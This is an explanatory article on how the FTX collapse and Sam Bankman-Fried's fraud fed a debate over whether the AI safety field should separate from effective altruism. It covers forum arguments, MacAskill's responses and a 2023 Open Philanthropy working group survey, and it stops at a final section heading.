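# The FTX collapse and the argument over separating AI risk from effective altruism

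## Effective altruism, AI risk and the failure of FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange where customers deposited money to buy, sell and hold digital currencies, failed in November 2022. A year later, a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Bankman-Fried was also the best-known donor to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with their money and time. Much of the work on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, had developed within EA and depended largely on its donors. FTX's failure therefore started an argument over whether people who work on AI risk should keep sharing institutions, funders and a name with effective altruists.

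### The movement and its causes

The movement's ideas grew from an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Most people agree that a passer-by ought to save a drowning child even if it ruins their clothes. Singer held that distance makes no moral difference, so people with money to spare have the same kind of duty to strangers dying abroad. According to an Agence France-Presse explainer published in The Standard in October 2026, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income.

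The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, when MacAskill and Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA runs the movement's main conferences and online forum but does not direct the movement. According to CEA's *Press kit*, some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others do with the same resources. If that is right, the choice of cause matters far more than the size of the gift, which explains why the movement compares causes that most donors would never consider together. CEA also stresses that it keeps no register of affiliates and that no organisation can formally join effective altruism. An organisation that later wants to leave the movement therefore has no formal membership to give up.

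Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who supports effective altruism, told Agence France-Presse that the movement has three big causes: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and, "the most controversial one", global catastrophic risk. The poverty work is mostly cheap medicine and prevention, and the standard example is insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria. The animal work has meant campaigns to stop large companies buying eggs from caged hens. Global catastrophic risk includes engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Effective altruists look for problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and the neglect test favoured AI risk when hardly anyone worked on it. Global health and development still received more than 60% of the grant dollars from organisations associated with the movement between 2012 and 2023, by CEA's count.

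### How AI risk came in

Singer argued that physical distance is no excuse for failing to help people. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, extends this argument to distance in time. It has three premises: future people matter as much as people alive today, there may be vastly more of them, and people now can affect how their lives go. Extinction would prevent all those future lives. By this reasoning, even a small reduction in the probability of extinction can outweigh a large benefit to people alive today, so longtermists who think AI could cause extinction will rank it among their highest priorities. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) presented such arguments to general readers.

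CEA insists that effective altruism and longtermism are not synonymous and that many effective altruists reject longtermism. Concern about AI doesn't strictly require longtermism either, because someone who expects dangerous AI within a few decades has enough reason to worry for the sake of people already alive.

AI risk also entered effective altruism through the rationalists, an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and cares about reasoning well under uncertainty. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, so the worry is older than effective altruism. The institute he co-founded to work on the problem, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom both existed before the movement had a name. Effective altruists took up the problem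 from these circles, with which they shared many members, and brought recruits and money to it.

AI researchers outside both communities had a part in this too. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 as the landmark event for the safe development of AI. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. Those signatures are evidence against the claim that AI safety, the research, policy work and advocacy meant to reduce AI risk, was purely a creation of effective altruism.

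Still, effective altruism was much more closely tied to AI safety than to global health, although global health received more of the money. Health ministries, United Nations agencies, universities and old charities were fighting malaria long before GiveWell recommended bed nets. If effective altruism had vanished in 2022, some of those programmes would have had smaller budgets, but the field would have kept its own journals, careers and public standing. AI safety had little of this. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described a nascent research community that still had no independent conference and had drawn interest from philanthropies concerned with long-term existential risk. CEA itself credits the movement's funding and organising with helping to establish or support the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center and METR, a spinoff of the Alignment Research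 Center that evaluates AI models. CEA wrote this account for journalists and has an incentive to claim successes, but the claim also links the movement to a controversial cause, so it is not just self-promotion.

The tie was also social. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community ethnographically, observing its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that they found a close-knit network that had roots in effective altruism and longtermism, shared a jargon, relied heavily on trust and reputation, and was at risk of everyone coming to think alike. In such a network, the same few people may advise a donor, sit on a charity's board and speak for the field in public.

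There were also few donors. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, was long the largest funder of AI safety. Bankman-Fried joined them in 2022, giving so much that The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* called him and Moskovitz the movement's two principal donors. There are still few donors. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to enter the field, listed four grantmakers for newcomers seeking money, with Coefficient Giving first and the only government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, last.

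### Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's link with effective altruism began before he made his fortune. As an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he had lunch with MacAskill and told him that he wanted to work on animal welfare. MacAskill suggested that he could do more good by earning a great deal and donating most of it, according to a New York Times report that Deccan Herald carried in November 2022. Effective altruists call this "earning to give". They reason that a charity can usually find another employee, while a well-paid trader who gives away half their salary can pay for several. Bankman-Fried went into finance, founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and opened FTX in 2019. Throughout, he told journalists that he was making money to give it away.

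Some of the people who built Alameda with Bankman-Fried came from the movement, and a group of them left in 2018 after a dispute with him. What effective altruists had heard about that dispute later became contentious. In the comments on *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, which Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues posted in November 2022, a former CEA employee, Kerry Vaughan, wrote that those who left had complained of reckless risks and poor control over money, and that leading effective altruists had heard about this. Vaughan did not allege that anyone at the fund knew of a fraud. One former Alameda employee called Vaughan's summary inaccurate, especially about how the departures came about. Another thought it overstated but broadly right, and remembered in Bankman-Fried "a flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards". These recollections were written after the collapse,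 and one of the writers admitted to having clashed with him more than anyone else at the firm. They show that doubts existed by 2018, but not who had heard them.

In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to make grants for humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and pandemic preparedness. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, ran it with a small team, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that the fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Bankman-Fried was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

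Two features of this arrangement mattered when FTX failed. First, few people stood between the donor and the recipients. The parent foundation's board consisted of three of Bankman-Fried's executives, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, all of whom later pleaded guilty to crimes at his companies. The fund's two largest grants went to Longview, a philanthropic adviser, and to CEA, and both Beckstead and MacAskill had roles at each. Second, the foundation had no endowment, so the fund could pay the grants it had promised only as long as FTX could keep providing money. Asked about an endowment in October 2022, Bankman-Fried told the New York Times that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he was not liquid enough.

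Bankman-Fried's influence caused unease before FTX collapsed. In August 2022 Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher on existential risk, complained to *The New Yorker* that effective altruists now had to listen to him on public policy because he had the money.

### The collapse, by date

Bankman-Fried told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from the company's own assets. He moved billions of dollars of those deposits to Alameda, and had FTX's code altered so that Alameda could withdraw almost without limit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, the money went to investments, real estate, political contributions and the repayment of Alameda's loans. An exchange that has used its customers' deposits this way can operate normally until many of them try to withdraw at once.

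In early November 2022, the rival exchange Binance announced that it would sell its holding of a digital token that FTX had issued, and customers withdrew $6 billion from FTX in three days, according to California Insider's *FTX Founder Sam Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years in Prison for Fraud*. FTX could not pay the remaining withdrawal requests.

The five people behind the Future Fund (Beckstead, MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit and Ketan Ramakrishnan) resigned together on Thursday 10 November. They wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had financed the fund, and that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had already committed. FTX filed for bankruptcy on Friday 11 November.

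News coverage of the FTX collapse mentioned AI from the start, although the fraud did not involve it. *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants (updated)* (2022), published by Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, listed philosophy projects on AI among the work at risk. In its article on the resignations, Gizmodo reported that critics thought longtermism and worries about rogue AI drew the movement away from present economic and social problems.

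In November 2023 a jury in New York found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and on 28 March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Prosecutors put the theft from customers at more than $8 billion. Bankman-Fried has maintained that FTX was short of cash but had enough assets to repay everyone. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in June 2026 held that this would be no defence, because the fraud was complete as soon as he moved customers' money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it (The Spokesman-Review, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*). In September 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction. He argued that the trial judge had wrongly kept out evidence that customers could be repaid, and he says they since have been, with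 interest (The Block, *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction*, 2026).

### What MacAskill and others said

MacAskill responded on Twitter on 11 November. He thought it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customer deposits to bail out Alameda, but said he was not certain and promised to apologize if new information cleared them. If they had committed fraud, he wrote, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He described rage at Bankman-Fried and "self-hatred for falling for this deception". MacAskill granted that Bankman-Fried owed part of his goodwill to ideas MacAskill had spent his career promoting, and wrote, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." He also admitted that he had probably been wrong to think worries about the misuse of the movement's ideas were speculative and unlikely.

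His main defence was that the movement had always condemned the idea that the ends justify the means, and he cited passages from his own book and from Ord's as evidence. Kahn noticed a weakness in those passages. They warn against doing harm for the greater good partly because the bad publicity would hurt the cause more than the harm helped it. That reason is weakest for someone who expects never to be found out. The Spokesman-Review reports that, at the sentencing, Kaplan said Bankman-Fried knew he was doing wrong and had made "a very bad bet" that he would not be caught. This fits the worry well, but it cannot show that Bankman-Fried learned to think this way from effective altruism. One of his former colleagues at Alameda thought he had not, and that he had always seemed more interested in power than in doing good.

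Moskovitz was blunter than MacAskill. He wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or supplied a convenient rationalisation for it, and added, "Either is bad." Readers on the movement's forum asked what MacAskill had done to check on FTX before publicly associating himself with it, and why he had tried to interest Elon Musk in buying Twitter together with Bankman-Fried. Some replied in his defence that professional investors with far more at stake had also missed the fraud. Others responded that those investors, unlike MacAskill, had not known Bankman-Fried personally for a decade. MacAskill first discussed the subject at length in April 2024, in two podcasts and a forum post, *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024).

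### AI risk, AI ethics and the positions in the dispute

Many of the sharpest critics of the tie between AI risk and effective altruism come from AI ethics, a field of research and advocacy on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. They also want AI companies regulated, but for different reasons. AI ethics has a separate history, with roots in critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics. AI safety researchers tend to see a system pursuing the wrong objective, while AI ethics researchers ask who chose the objective and who is harmed by it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured the distance between the two fields in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It sorted papers and authors by the vocabulary they used and found that 83.1%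 of co-authorships joined people in the same category. Still, about half of the authors in that network (2,328 of 4,564) had used terms from both vocabularies.

"Separation" can mean a change of name, funding, staff or governance, and people in the dispute have often argued for one of these while their opponents answered another. One camp inside the field wants AI safety to become a separate movement with its own institutions and spokespeople. Another wants to keep the connection with effective altruism and be open about it. Some critics say AI risk is effective altruist ideology and no more credible than the movement itself, while their opponents reply that the origin of a claim does not settle whether it is true. Critics also accuse effective altruist donors of gaining hidden influence over AI policy and AI companies. By late 2026 the Trump administration was attacking the movement by name,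 blaming it for spreading exaggerated fears of AI.

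## The case for a separate AI safety movement

A week after FTX filed for bankruptcy, effective altruists were already debating whether to break up their community, and by August 2023 MacAskill was recommending that AI safety have its own movement. Some supporters of a split worried that effective altruism's reputation would harm AI safety, while others worried that AI safety was growing fast enough to crowd out effective altruism's other causes. Many people had both worries, but the two call for different remedies. People worried about reputation will want AI safety groups to drop their visible links with effective altruism and will care who runs them, whereas people worried about crowding may be satisfied once AI safety has its own events and student groups, even if CEA organises them.

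### Protecting AI safety from the movement's reputation

In *EA is a global community*, David Manheim (18 November 2022) asked whether effective altruism should be a community at all. He wrote that members had trusted Bankman-Fried partly because they thought everyone else in the movement did. In his view, a group that trusts people by default can only work while it is small, and effective altruism had grown too large. It could build central institutions to vet people or stop trying to be a single global community, and he wanted members to consider the second option. People would still read the books, give money and see their friends, but "being an EA" would no longer be an identity. Recruitment on campuses would end, and conferences for particular causes and careers would replace EA Global, CEA's general conference series.

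Manheim's proposal covered every cause, but the discussion under his post soon turned to AI. Chris Leong, who worked mainly on AI safety, objected that the field depends on talented people and that the community supplied them. Manheim answered that AI safety should be promoted "as a cause, not as a community". More and more machine learning researchers accepted that AI posed a risk, and he thought it better to educate them than to draw them into a community with goals they didn't share and didn't need to.

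The reputational argument for separation is that AI developers may be less willing to adopt safety methods they associate with effective altruism. A charity can hand out bed nets without converting anyone to its philosophy, but a safety technique helps only if the people who build AI systems use it, and most of them are not effective altruists. A commenter on Manheim's post, writing as HausdorffSpace, worried that many people saw AI safety as "that weird idea coming from EA/rationalist folks". Fair or not, the commenter argued, the field had to be popular and uncontroversial for developers to adopt its methods widely. HausdorffSpace wanted to see alignment papers, which study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, at the main machine learning conferences, and guessed that some distance from effective altruism and longtermism would help. The commenter was still happy for effective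 altruist donors to support the research.

Manheim agreed that AI safety should separate from effective altruism but warned against also separating it from the rest of machine learning. He expected a separate discipline to end up like cybersecurity, where engineers build dangerous products and specialists then patch the most obvious holes. On this view, the purpose of leaving effective altruism is to bring AI safety closer to the people who build AI.

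*Thoughts on EA, post-FTX*, a forum post mostly written in February 2023, makes the fullest version of the argument based on FTX itself. Many people had promoted effective altruism mainly to recruit people to work on extinction risks. The post calls it surprising on its face that moral philosophy and global health should be the way to bring people into AI safety, and it answers three reasons given for this approach. The first was that effective altruism had been unusually good at persuading people, but its reputation had now collapsed. The second was that AI risk seemed too strange to raise directly, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and progress in AI had made it much less so. The third was that recruits who came through effective altruism seemed more trustworthy because they cared about the problem for the right reasons, but after Bankman-Fried an interest in effective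 altruism was a weaker sign of good character.

The post also argues that people who work in government and policy could lose standing if others connected them with effective altruism, so the movement might harm more of them as it grew. It recommends talking directly about AI safety, which it describes as a relatively clean slate, and building the field around that.

The post also raises a serious doubt about its own proposal. If effective altruists founded an AI safety community, they might bring along the habits the post blames for FTX, such as a taste for risk and a readiness to break norms for the greater good. People could use the belief that AI could kill everyone to justify reckless acts just as easily, and the post suggests that some crimes, such as attacks on AI researchers, might even become more likely. A new community would at least have a chance to set better rules at the start,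 whereas merely renaming effective altruism would be deceptive and would not change how people behave.

Several readers disputed the premise that effective altruism's reputation had collapsed. One, who had helped survey both effective altruists and the public, reported a fairly limited fall in morale inside the movement and small negative effects outside it, including among students at elite American universities. This commenter added that FTX might have hurt longtermist work at least as much as it hurt effective altruism, in which case AI safety would not gain much by leaving. Newer data, announced in another comment, showed "a clear and sizable deterioration" across several measures of the movement. But the case for separation depends most on what policymakers and machine learning researchers thought, and surveys of members, students or the general public are only weak evidence of that.

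Effective altruism could also hold AI safety back without any scandal, because people who would be interested in AI safety might not find it there. David Nash made this point in September 2023, in the comments on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (Barnes, 2023). He thought AI safety might have missed chances to grow because it lacked a larger, separate identity. At EA Global in London that year, he had met someone who had already finished an AI safety fellowship but didn't know the conference covered AI safety until another person suggested going. Nash supposed that there were many such people, who would have become involved earlier if they had known where to look. This is one anecdote, and the people who never got involved are hard to count, but the problem is plausible because an engineer couldn't tell from the name "effective altruism" that it includes work on AI.

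### Protecting effective altruism from AI safety

MacAskill's recommendation came from the opposite worry. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, published in August 2023, Banerjee described his year as president of Columbia University's effective altruism group before he resigned and left the movement. He wrote that every highly engaged effective altruist he knew had converged on AI safety as the most pressing problem, and he listed this among the faults in how student groups reasoned.

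In a long comment, MacAskill replied that he too had felt social pressure to hold certain beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. His biggest worry about his own views was that he might hold very different ones if he had moved in other circles. He traced the problem to the movement trying both to work out what is true and to change the world. Someone who thinks the end of the world is near will see a person who disagrees as useless at best and a source of misinformation at worst. Student groups also have a measurement problem, because an organiser can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

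His leading guess at a remedy was that AI safety, now that it was big and getting a lot of attention, "should have its own movement, separate from EA". He noted that AI safety was "more homegrown" than global health and farm animal welfare. If AI safety had its own infrastructure, effective altruism could go back to asking how to do the most good and offering a range of answers, instead of one increasingly common answer.

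Otherwise, he feared, "AI safety will end up eating EA". He was still very worried about the next five to ten years and wanted significantly more resources for AI safety. But he wanted effective altruism to survive, partly in case AI progress slowed down, the problem attracted so much attention that it was no longer neglected, or the argument for AI safety proved wrong in important ways. The world would then still need people willing to compare causes afresh. Even if none of this happened, there were other ways to do good.

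MacAskill also thought the movement's leading researchers held more varied views than its atmosphere suggested. He said most researchers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute were fairly sceptical that AI threatened human existence, and Open Philanthropy divided its money among many causes. A commenter under Banerjee's post disagreed, saying that everything except AI safety already looked like an afterthought, and cited as one example Wytham Abbey, a £15 million venue advertised mainly for work on AI and existential risk. Others corrected the commenter's figures for Open Philanthropy, which had given most of its money to causes outside longtermism.

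The argument then narrowed to what funders spend on building communities, where AI safety has an advantage. A donor who cares about malaria can pay people outside the movement to hand out bed nets, so that cause needs money more than members. AI safety needs people who will work out for themselves what needs doing, so each recruit is worth more. If funders judge student groups by the value of their recruits, they will favour groups that produce AI safety researchers, and the membership will come to consist largely of people recruited for AI. AI could therefore dominate a movement that spent most of its money on other causes. One commenter warned that this could happen whether or not AI is the most important cause.

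On 18 September 2023, Tom Barnes presented three diagrams of the relationship between effective altruism and AI safety, which he called rough and very uncertain speculation. The first showed how AI safety, global health and animal welfare related to effective altruism up to about 2022, and the second showed how this had changed as AI safety grew. In the third, which Barnes preferred, effective altruism and AI safety both grow into new fields rather than into each other. He wrote that effective altruism would ideally relate to AI safety as it already did to animal welfare or global health, as one of many contributors to a field that does not depend on it. He left out long-term risks other than AI and asked readers not to take the shapes too literally.

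One reader estimated that effective altruism makes up about 1% or less of global health, since effective altruists spent about $400 million on it in 2021 while the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health. People in global health therefore have many other places to go, and they can leave if effective altruism feels like an AI safety club. Some who attended EA Global had told this reader that they weren't sure it was still for them. Nick Laing, who shared the concern, had asked the organisers of a Boston conference whether he should attend. They expected about 10% of attendees to focus on global health and development, and hoped about 15% of the content would. He found that encouraging, but said he would hesitate if there were half as many.

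Michael Plant compared effective altruism to a university, where people come to learn how they can do the most good and many then leave to do it. AI safety had developed within effective altruism, but Plant expected it to form its own ecosystem in time, after which nobody would need to take part in effective altruism to work on AI. On this view, separation would be a sign that effective altruism had done its job. He added that a university still matters after its students graduate, because new students keep arriving and some people have to stay and teach them.

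In the same discussion, Manheim applied effective altruism's own test of whether a cause is neglected. He said that six months earlier, a reasonable estimate of the number of people in AI safety was in the high hundreds. Since then, major governments had taken an interest, and he thought the UK's taskforce and related groups alone must have hired a hundred people. He also said that many "EA" AI safety people had never accepted ideas such as impartiality between causes. He was glad they were trying to prevent a disaster they thought was close, but said they didn't need effective altruism to do it.

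Another commenter asked what Barnes had based his diagrams on besides intuition. Anyone who works on AI and spends a lot of time on the forum will naturally think effective altruism revolves around AI. People who read this claim may then stay away, which would make it true. MacAskill and Barnes both offered their proposals as guesses, and neither had measured how much AI safety had displaced other causes.

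The argument also depends partly on how soon we get transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as an industrial revolution. One forum contributor thought that a movement devoted to AI looked better if transformative AI was less than ten years away. If it was more than thirty years away, effective altruism looked better, because its members can switch causes as knowledge changes and recruit people who then recruit others. An 18-year-old student would usually need at least five years of preparation before contributing, and so might miss half of a ten-year window. Another contributor replied that if AI arrives quickly, the world will change quickly too, and people who can switch causes will be more useful than ever.

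### The working group of 2023

Some of the people who could act on these arguments had already discussed them in private. In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy convened a group to discuss whether the movement should shift its outreach from effective altruism as a whole to its separate causes. He invited Claire Zabel and James Snowden from Open Philanthropy, Max Dalton and Nicole Ross from CEA, Niel Bowerman from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, and MacAskill, who took part as a member of the Global Priorities Institute. Another Open Philanthropy staff member organised the work and wrote the report, *Update on cause area focus working group*.

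Members exchanged memos and gathered a little evidence on how FTX had changed opinions of effective altruism among the audiences they cared about. The group met only twice, partly because it struggled to find disagreements that would change what anyone did. It ended with an anonymous survey, which eight people answered. The organiser encouraged them to guess off the cuff, so the decimal places in the results deserve little weight.

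The main question was how far to rebalance outreach, on a scale where 0 meant putting everything into outreach framed as effective altruism, 5 meant keeping the existing split, and 10 meant putting everything into outreach framed around particular causes. Answers generally fell between 6 and 8, with one person at 3. So most of the group wanted a moderate shift towards specific causes, though some members worried that going too far would sacrifice outreach that had worked well. Members rated the other proposals from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree), with 5 as neutral.

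| Proposal or claim | Answers from the eight respondents |
|---|---|
| CEA should replace at least one EA Global with a conference on existential risk or AI risk | 7 to 9, mean 7.9 |
| CEA should stop running EA Global, at least in its current form | 1 to 3 |
| Effective altruists should stop using the term "effective altruism" | 0 to 3 |
| CEA should run only conferences about specific causes or questions | Three people at 6 to 9, five at 1 to 4 |
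| CEA should give the EA Forum a name without "EA" in it | Three people at 6 to 8, five at 1 to 4 |
| Open Philanthropy should generously fund promising AI safety community-building | Seven people at 7 to 9, one neutral |
| 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on longtermism and existential risk | Five people at 6 to 10, two at 2 to 4, one neutral |
| Much outreach understates, to a problematic degree, how far existential risk motivates it | Six people at 6 to 8, two at 3 |

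The group did not want to wind up effective altruism or hide its name. Its most concrete recommendation was the new conference, though the organiser thought people supported it mostly to learn something from trying it. They agreed less on whether it would be a good permanent change. Three members wanted CEA to run only conferences on specific causes, yet nobody wanted it to stop running EA Global. Presumably those three preferred the existing conferences to none.

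The last two rows of the table concern honesty, which neither of the two motives covers. Six of the eight thought that a good deal of outreach was presented as being about doing good in general, while its organisers cared mostly about existential risk. If that is right, someone might join a student group to help the poor and find that its leaders hoped to turn them into an AI researcher. An openly labelled AI safety group would avoid this. In the comments, the web director of 80,000 Hours replied that the charity already ranked existential risks first on its page of the world's most pressing problems, but agreed that it could make this more obvious. The director later reported adding text on the subject to the front page and several other pages.

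Some commenters on the report criticized who had taken part. One observed that many members of the group were current or former trustees or senior executives of Effective Ventures, the parent charity of CEA and 80,000 Hours, which was then under scrutiny by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. Nobody represented animal welfare, and another commenter would have liked someone from a group working on present-day problems. A third was uneasy that a funder had led a discussion about the movement's future, and asked whether "cause-specific" meant AI safety in practice. The survey records the opinions of eight people, several with influence over grants and conferences, and does not show how many effective altruists wanted separation.

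The group had no decision-making power, and its organiser knew of no radical changes that the organisations planned. CEA was looking into making one of the following year's large conferences explicitly about existential risk, partly at Open Philanthropy's prompting. Open Philanthropy's longtermist community growth team expected to spend a larger share of its budget on recruiting for specific longtermist causes and a smaller share on effective altruism in general, though it still planned to invest meaningfully in effective altruism. That shift had begun independently of the group.

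### How far FTX caused the calls for separation

The working group's report attributes the discussion to the FTX collapse, rapid progress in AI, and wider acceptance that AI might be dangerous. In the survey, respondents rated how badly FTX and related events had damaged the effective altruism brand, on a scale where 5 meant moderate damage and 10 catastrophic. Their answers ranged from 3 to 6 and averaged 4.5. Respondents who thought the damage was only moderate had little reason to abandon the name, and they kept it. Seven of them agreed, however, that it was best to avoid big media campaigns about effective altruism for the foreseeable future.

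One commenter, who had proposed a separate AI safety field before FTX failed, called the collapse "a minor influence compared to the increased interest in AI risk". The commenter gave reasons that did not depend on Bankman-Fried, arguing that hardly anyone was building an AI safety movement outside effective altruist and longtermist circles, and that newcomers might find the subject hidden behind "donating 10% and going vegan". The commenter also argued that effective altruism suffered because AI safety was taking up space in it when it should have had its own institutions.

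Manheim's post explicitly linked the case for separation to FTX, and several people asked in the comments how splitting up the community would have prevented the fraud. Devin Kalish argued that Bankman-Fried would have offered money to the same causes, and that they would probably have taken it, even if no community had connected them. Kalish also found it a little perverse to use such a difficult time to promote an unrelated hobbyhorse. Manheim conceded that the community could not have stopped Bankman-Fried, but thought it could have been independent enough of him that members would not have automatically trusted a stranger.

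The FTX collapse therefore matters much more to the reputational argument for separation than to the fear that AI safety would absorb effective altruism. It gave the reputational argument its urgency and its best example, and most of *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* depends on it. The fear of absorption came from the growth of AI safety, and MacAskill's reasons for a separate movement would have held even if FTX had been an honest business. Public interest in AI rose sharply in the months after the collapse, so the timing alone cannot show whether the collapse or the growth of AI safety did more to bring the idea of separation into the mainstream of effective altruism.

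### What separation meant in practice

When a reader of MacAskill's comment asked what a separate movement would look like, another suggested conferences, university groups and local meet-ups devoted to AI safety. The same people would attend both kinds of event at first, but the two communities would gradually separate. People who care about AI could then meet without encountering the rest of effective altruism, and nobody would have to renounce it.

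The two motives can call for different kinds of conference. If CEA turns one of its EA Globals into an AI risk conference, the others have more room for global health and animal welfare. But a commenter on the working group's report asked whether the new event would be for effective altruists interested in AI safety or for anyone interested in it. The commenter thought that opening it to anyone was a reason against having an organiser affiliated with effective altruism, although it was hard to say who else would do the work. CEA could perhaps handle the logistics if it took care over branding and invitations.

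University groups were easier to separate, because students could start new ones for AI safety. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, a forum post by someone who had spent a year building AI safety groups, argues for them over effective altruism groups, mostly because they had done better at universities that had both. One commenter under Banerjee's post suggested instead that AI safety need not be a movement at all, as most global health work is not, and that this would be the simplest protection against groupthink.

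The proposals about spokespeople were mostly for people and organisations to stop speaking for one another. Manheim wanted each organisation to handle its own public relations, so that no one had to defend effective altruism as a whole. *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* likewise expressed the hope that people's reputations would become less tied to one another's. Under this model, an AI safety organisation would answer for its own conduct but not for a scandal at an effective altruist charity.

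Funding was the hardest thing to separate from effective altruism, and few of the proposals tried to. HausdorffSpace expected effective altruist donors to keep supporting the research, and seven of the eight people in Berger's survey wanted Open Philanthropy to give generously to AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy's planned shift towards cause-specific recruiting would move money to a different kind of group but keep the same grantmaker. A new AI safety group could therefore have its own name, members and conference and still depend on the fortune of Moskovitz and Tuna.

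## The case for keeping the connection and stating it

People who oppose separation think that an AI safety group with its own name and a grant from Open Philanthropy should say yes when asked whether it has anything to do with effective altruism. In their view, hiding the connection misleads the public, and AI safety's early start is evidence that the movement's methods work. They also think AI safety needs critics who care about other causes, and they worry that recruits who never learn the underlying ethics will work on less important problems. They mostly object to people denying or belittling the connection, and to AI safety groups replacing general effective altruism groups. Few of them want every AI safety group to call itself effective altruist.

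### Honesty about the connection

After FTX failed, many people who had happily called themselves effective altruists began to say that they were "EA adjacent". Matt Reardon, who writes on the movement's forum as Mjreard, criticized this habit in *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma*. His examples were two prominent people at Anthropic with close personal ties to the movement who had answered questions about it as though they barely knew it. Reardon did not call the answers lies, and he allowed that someone might have quoted them unfairly. But he thought such evasions would backfire, because anyone who asks probably knows something about the person's past already, so a vague answer won't convince them and suggests there is something to hide. He thought a few plain sentences would be enough. The speaker could say, for example, that they had been involved for several years, still liked the core ideas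 and saw their present work as distinct from them.

In a later post, *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* (May 2025), Reardon objected to AI safety researchers disparaging effective altruism, but he did not mind people quietly leaving the forum or explaining AI safety without mentioning the movement. He accepted that the negative associations of labels get in the way of broad alliances, so people who work on AI safety need not emphasize the movement. But he argued that intelligent listeners will trace particular views about AI back to effective altruism, so a researcher who disparages the movement also damages those views.

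He attributed the evasiveness to trauma. He thought people who had built their lives around effective altruism imagined that the whole world blamed them for FTX, when most outsiders hardly knew the movement existed. If he is right, the connection hurts AI safety's reputation less than those who want separation fear. But he cited no polling, and the few outsiders who do know the movement may include the officials and engineers whom AI safety advocates most need to persuade.

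Readers of *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* suggested other reasons for keeping a distance. One felt let down by the movement's leaders, and compared effective altruism to Christianity, where a liberal Episcopalian might hesitate to say "Christian" to someone who has only heard of Mormons. Another thought that many people avoid the label because they want to be seen as impartial, just as a baseball fan's prediction carries less weight once everyone knows their team. A third pointed out that Anthropic's staff may simply disagree with effective altruists, many of whom still debate whether anyone can safely try to build very advanced AI. Reardon answered that people can qualify a label, and that "I don't do labels" gives the questioner no information.

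Pham (2024), in *On Owning Our EA Affiliation*, described an AI governance group that seems to have gained from openness. The group had always disclosed its Open Philanthropy funding and its founders' ties to effective altruism. When OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, people linked the attempt to effective altruists, and Pham expected the group to have lost trust. By its leaders' own account, contacts outside the movement instead came to them for help in understanding what had happened. Pham, a full-time organiser for the movement in Switzerland, also described the drawbacks of openness. People had declined to speak at events for public relations reasons, including one who offered to come if the event had a different name, and Pham had once missed out on a job partly because of the affiliation.

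Supporters of a separate field can accept nearly all of this. An organisation can publish its grants, and its staff can answer questions about their past, without sharing a name or a conference with its funders. In a reply to Reardon, for example, an AI safety researcher who had stopped identifying as an effective altruist thanked the movement's donors for funding the work and listed the doctrines the researcher rejected, including longtermism and utilitarianism. The label can also mislead. A development economist who does not worry about AI wrote under Pham's post that strangers in the San Francisco Bay Area who hear "EA" assume the speaker does. Honesty therefore rules out the evasions Reardon complained about, but does not settle whether AI safety should have its own institutions.

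### Credit for seeing AI risk early

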